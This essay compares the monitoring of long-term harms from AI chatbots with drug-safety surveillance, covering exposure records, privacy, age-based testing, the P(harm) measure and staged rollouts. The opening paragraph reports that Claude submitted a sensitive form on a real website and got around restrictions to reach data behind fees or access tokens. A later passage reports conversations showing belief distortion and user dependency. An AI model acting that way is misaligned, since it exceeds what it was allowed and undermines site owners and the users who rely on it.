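An incident report needs an event, a date, and usually an affected person, so it misses harms that have no date, such as a programmer never learning to debug. Anthropic's October 2026 report describes cases that fit this format well. In some, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged the real-world effects to be minimal, and it could notify each government agency involved because it knew which websites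 Claude had used.

Drug regulators have the same difficulty. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send them reports of suspected side effects, and these reports work well when the injury is unusual. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. Reports to a US database helped reveal the problem, and officials then issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for boys aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

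Reports work much less well when the injury is already common. Suppose a million people take a drug that causes 20 cases of a disease which would otherwise affect one of them. Doctors will notice 21 cases. If another drug taken by a million people raises their yearly risk of depression from 10% to 11%, it injures 10,000 of them, 500 times as many. But each looks like one of the 100,000 who would have become depressed anyway, so doctors have no particular reason to report them.

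To find the second kind of harm, researchers need to know who took the drug and what happened to everyone, including people who took something else. Prescription records make this possible. Graham and colleagues (2005) used a Californian health insurer's records to study the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx. Among 1.4 million people who had taken this general type of painkiller, the odds of serious heart disease were 59% higher on rofecoxib than on a close competitor, celecoxib. Individual reports could hardly have established this, because heart attacks are so common.

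Comparing two similar drugs also reduces the problem of self-selection, because people who take either drug tend to have similar conditions. Researchers could compare AI products in the same way. Lonely people may choose to use companion apps, but if users of one app become lonelier than similar users of another, their initial loneliness is less likely to explain the difference.

### An exposure record for AI

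The equivalent of a prescription record would show which model a person used, when, for how long, for what broad purpose, and whether features such as memory were on. Researchers would then have to link it to outside data, such as medical records, exam results or regular surveys, because a company's logs rarely show what later happened to users.

AI companies already hold much of the data on how people use their models. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes a study in which Anthropic analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that Claude might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, and signs of reliance or dependency in 1 in 2,500. Affected users at first rated these conversations positively, so a company that relied on ratings would miss the problem.

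The study counted conversations, so its rate doesn't show whether harm is accumulating in particular people. At 1 in 2,500, a million conversations include 400 with signs of reliance. Those could come from 400 people having one such conversation each, or from 40 people having ten each. The second possibility is much more worrying. Following the same accounts for a year would distinguish the two.

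ChatGPT has enough users for researchers to detect small changes in how often an outcome occurs, but they lack data on each person's outcome and permission to link it to that person's chatbot use. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% in some outcome takes about 15,000 people in each group, by the usual statistical standards. The Decoder puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million a week, so each group would be about 0.002% of it.

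That link would reduce people's privacy. A chat log may reveal why someone takes an antidepressant, while a pharmacy record might show only that they take it. Even a monthly count of someone's conversations about divorce could harm them if it leaked. Courts can also demand stored records. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case.

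The US Sentinel system for monitoring drug safety reduces this privacy risk by having hospitals and insurers keep their own records, run the regulator's analysis on them, and send back only summary results. AI companies could do something similar with volunteers, storing hours of use and broad categories instead of the text of their conversations. They would still have to match each volunteer's account to an outside record at some point, and a leak at that step would be the most harmful.

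The record would also have gaps, because people use several chatbots, share accounts, and run downloaded models that send usage data to no one. Prescription records have gaps too, since patients don't always take their pills. But nearly everyone who legally gets a prescription drug goes through a pharmacy, and AI use has no equivalent point where it could all be recorded. A record of consenting users of a few large services would be enough to study those services, but researchers would learn little from it about downloaded models, which are the hardest to withdraw.

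### Proposals for following people over time

Weidinger and colleagues argue that AI testing should learn from fields such as medicine and car safety, where tests before release and monitoring afterwards improve each other. In the US, for example, reports of medical devices that failed for some racial groups led to new guidance on whom to include in trials. The researchers report that by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with it. They call for more long-term studies and for shared institutions to pay for the work, since even conventional testing can be expensive. One run of a well-known benchmark set on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees and used 20,000 hours of processor time.

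The paper sets out a research programme but doesn't specify how long any study should last. It notes that AI is harder to study than drugs because it is unclear which outcome to follow. A drugmaker names the condition its drug treats, while developers design chatbots for almost any purpose.

Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that developers test AI as if every user were a typical adult, and they propose organising tests by the user's stage of life instead. They divide life into six stages and list five things that affect how easily AI can harm someone, including whether the person is still learning a skill that the AI performs. For people aged 18 to 25, they recommend measuring, among other things, how well users do tasks without AI over time, which would directly detect skills they had not learned.

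Williams and Scurrell's system has three layers: simulated users, expert testers, and continuous monitoring after release, which they model on drug safety. The monitoring would compare each age group with its own normal pattern, because opposite changes in different groups can cancel out in an overall average. They also want regulators to add up many minor signals instead of waiting for one serious incident, which directly addresses the weakness of incident reports.

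Companies could report what share of these combinations of age and vulnerability they have tested. They could easily score well on that measure with short tests, since a ten-minute simulation and a two-year study of real teenagers could each count as testing a combination. Setting a minimum length of follow-up for each combination would help. Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that nobody has validated their categories, and that differences between age groups may come from growing up with different technology. Monitoring by age also requires companies to know how old their users are.

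Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker (2026), in *From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare*, propose a more precise measure for medicine. P(harm) is the estimated probability, for a particular task and model version, that an encounter involving AI is followed by an adverse outcome of at least a set severity within a set time, adjusted for how ill the patients were. They want hospitals to watch for slow problems, including doctors who trust the AI too readily, skills that fade or never develop, and the same fault appearing in many hospitals that share a supplier.

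Setting the severity and the time in advance improves on waiting for complaints. But P(harm) counts everything that goes wrong after AI was involved, whether or not AI caused it. Suppose 3% of patients have a serious complication within 90 days. If 2.8% of similar patients would have had one anyway, the AI accounts for 0.2 percentage points. Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker say their measure cannot show cause without a valid comparison group. Both declare ties to companies in the field.

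P(harm) covers only encounters with AI, so it also misses the largest fall in detection in Poland, which was in colonoscopies that doctors did without AI. A hospital would have to track unassisted work as well, and keep one continuous record across software updates so that a new model version doesn't reset the count.

### Would long studies hold back useful products?

The obvious objection to long studies is that their results come too late. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and announced its successor ten weeks later, so a one-year study would report on a model that few people still used. Delay also harms people who would have benefited. If the trial results for colonoscopy hold up in ordinary practice, then for every 100 patients examined without AI while a study runs, about eight have growths that doctors miss but would have found with AI.

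Hardly anyone proposes requiring a year of testing before every release, though the objection would be strong against such a rule. Even drug regulators ask for only six months to a year of evidence before approving a long-term medicine, not 20 years, and then keep monitoring its safety. The evidence required can depend on what the developer claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | When it could be ready |
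|---|---|---|
| The model refuses dangerous requests within a conversation | Simulated and expert testing | Before release |
| Students who use it learn as much as others | Random assignment, then an exam without AI | After a school term |
| Daily use for a year does no harm on average | A year's follow-up with a comparison group | A year or more after release |
| A profession keeps its skills | Repeated tests without AI, and counts of trainees | After several years |

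A developer could release a model with evidence for the first claim and say plainly that it has none for the others. Later studies could test features that successive models share, such as memory, so that the results still apply when a new version replaces the one tested.

A gradual rollout can also provide a comparison group with almost no delay. A health service that can install AI in only ten hospitals a month could choose the order at random. For a while, it could compare hospitals that have AI with those still waiting, without increasing the average wait.

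A weakness of the reply is that a company can avoid the expensive rows of the table by making no claim about long-term use, even though people will use the product for years. A drug company has to name the use it wants approved, and the expected length of treatment determines how long the trial must be, but a chatbot's maker doesn't have to name a use. Regulators could instead base the duty on how the company designs and sells the product. An app that remembers its users, sends them messages when they have been away and charges by the year is plainly meant for long-term use, even if its terms of service don't say so.
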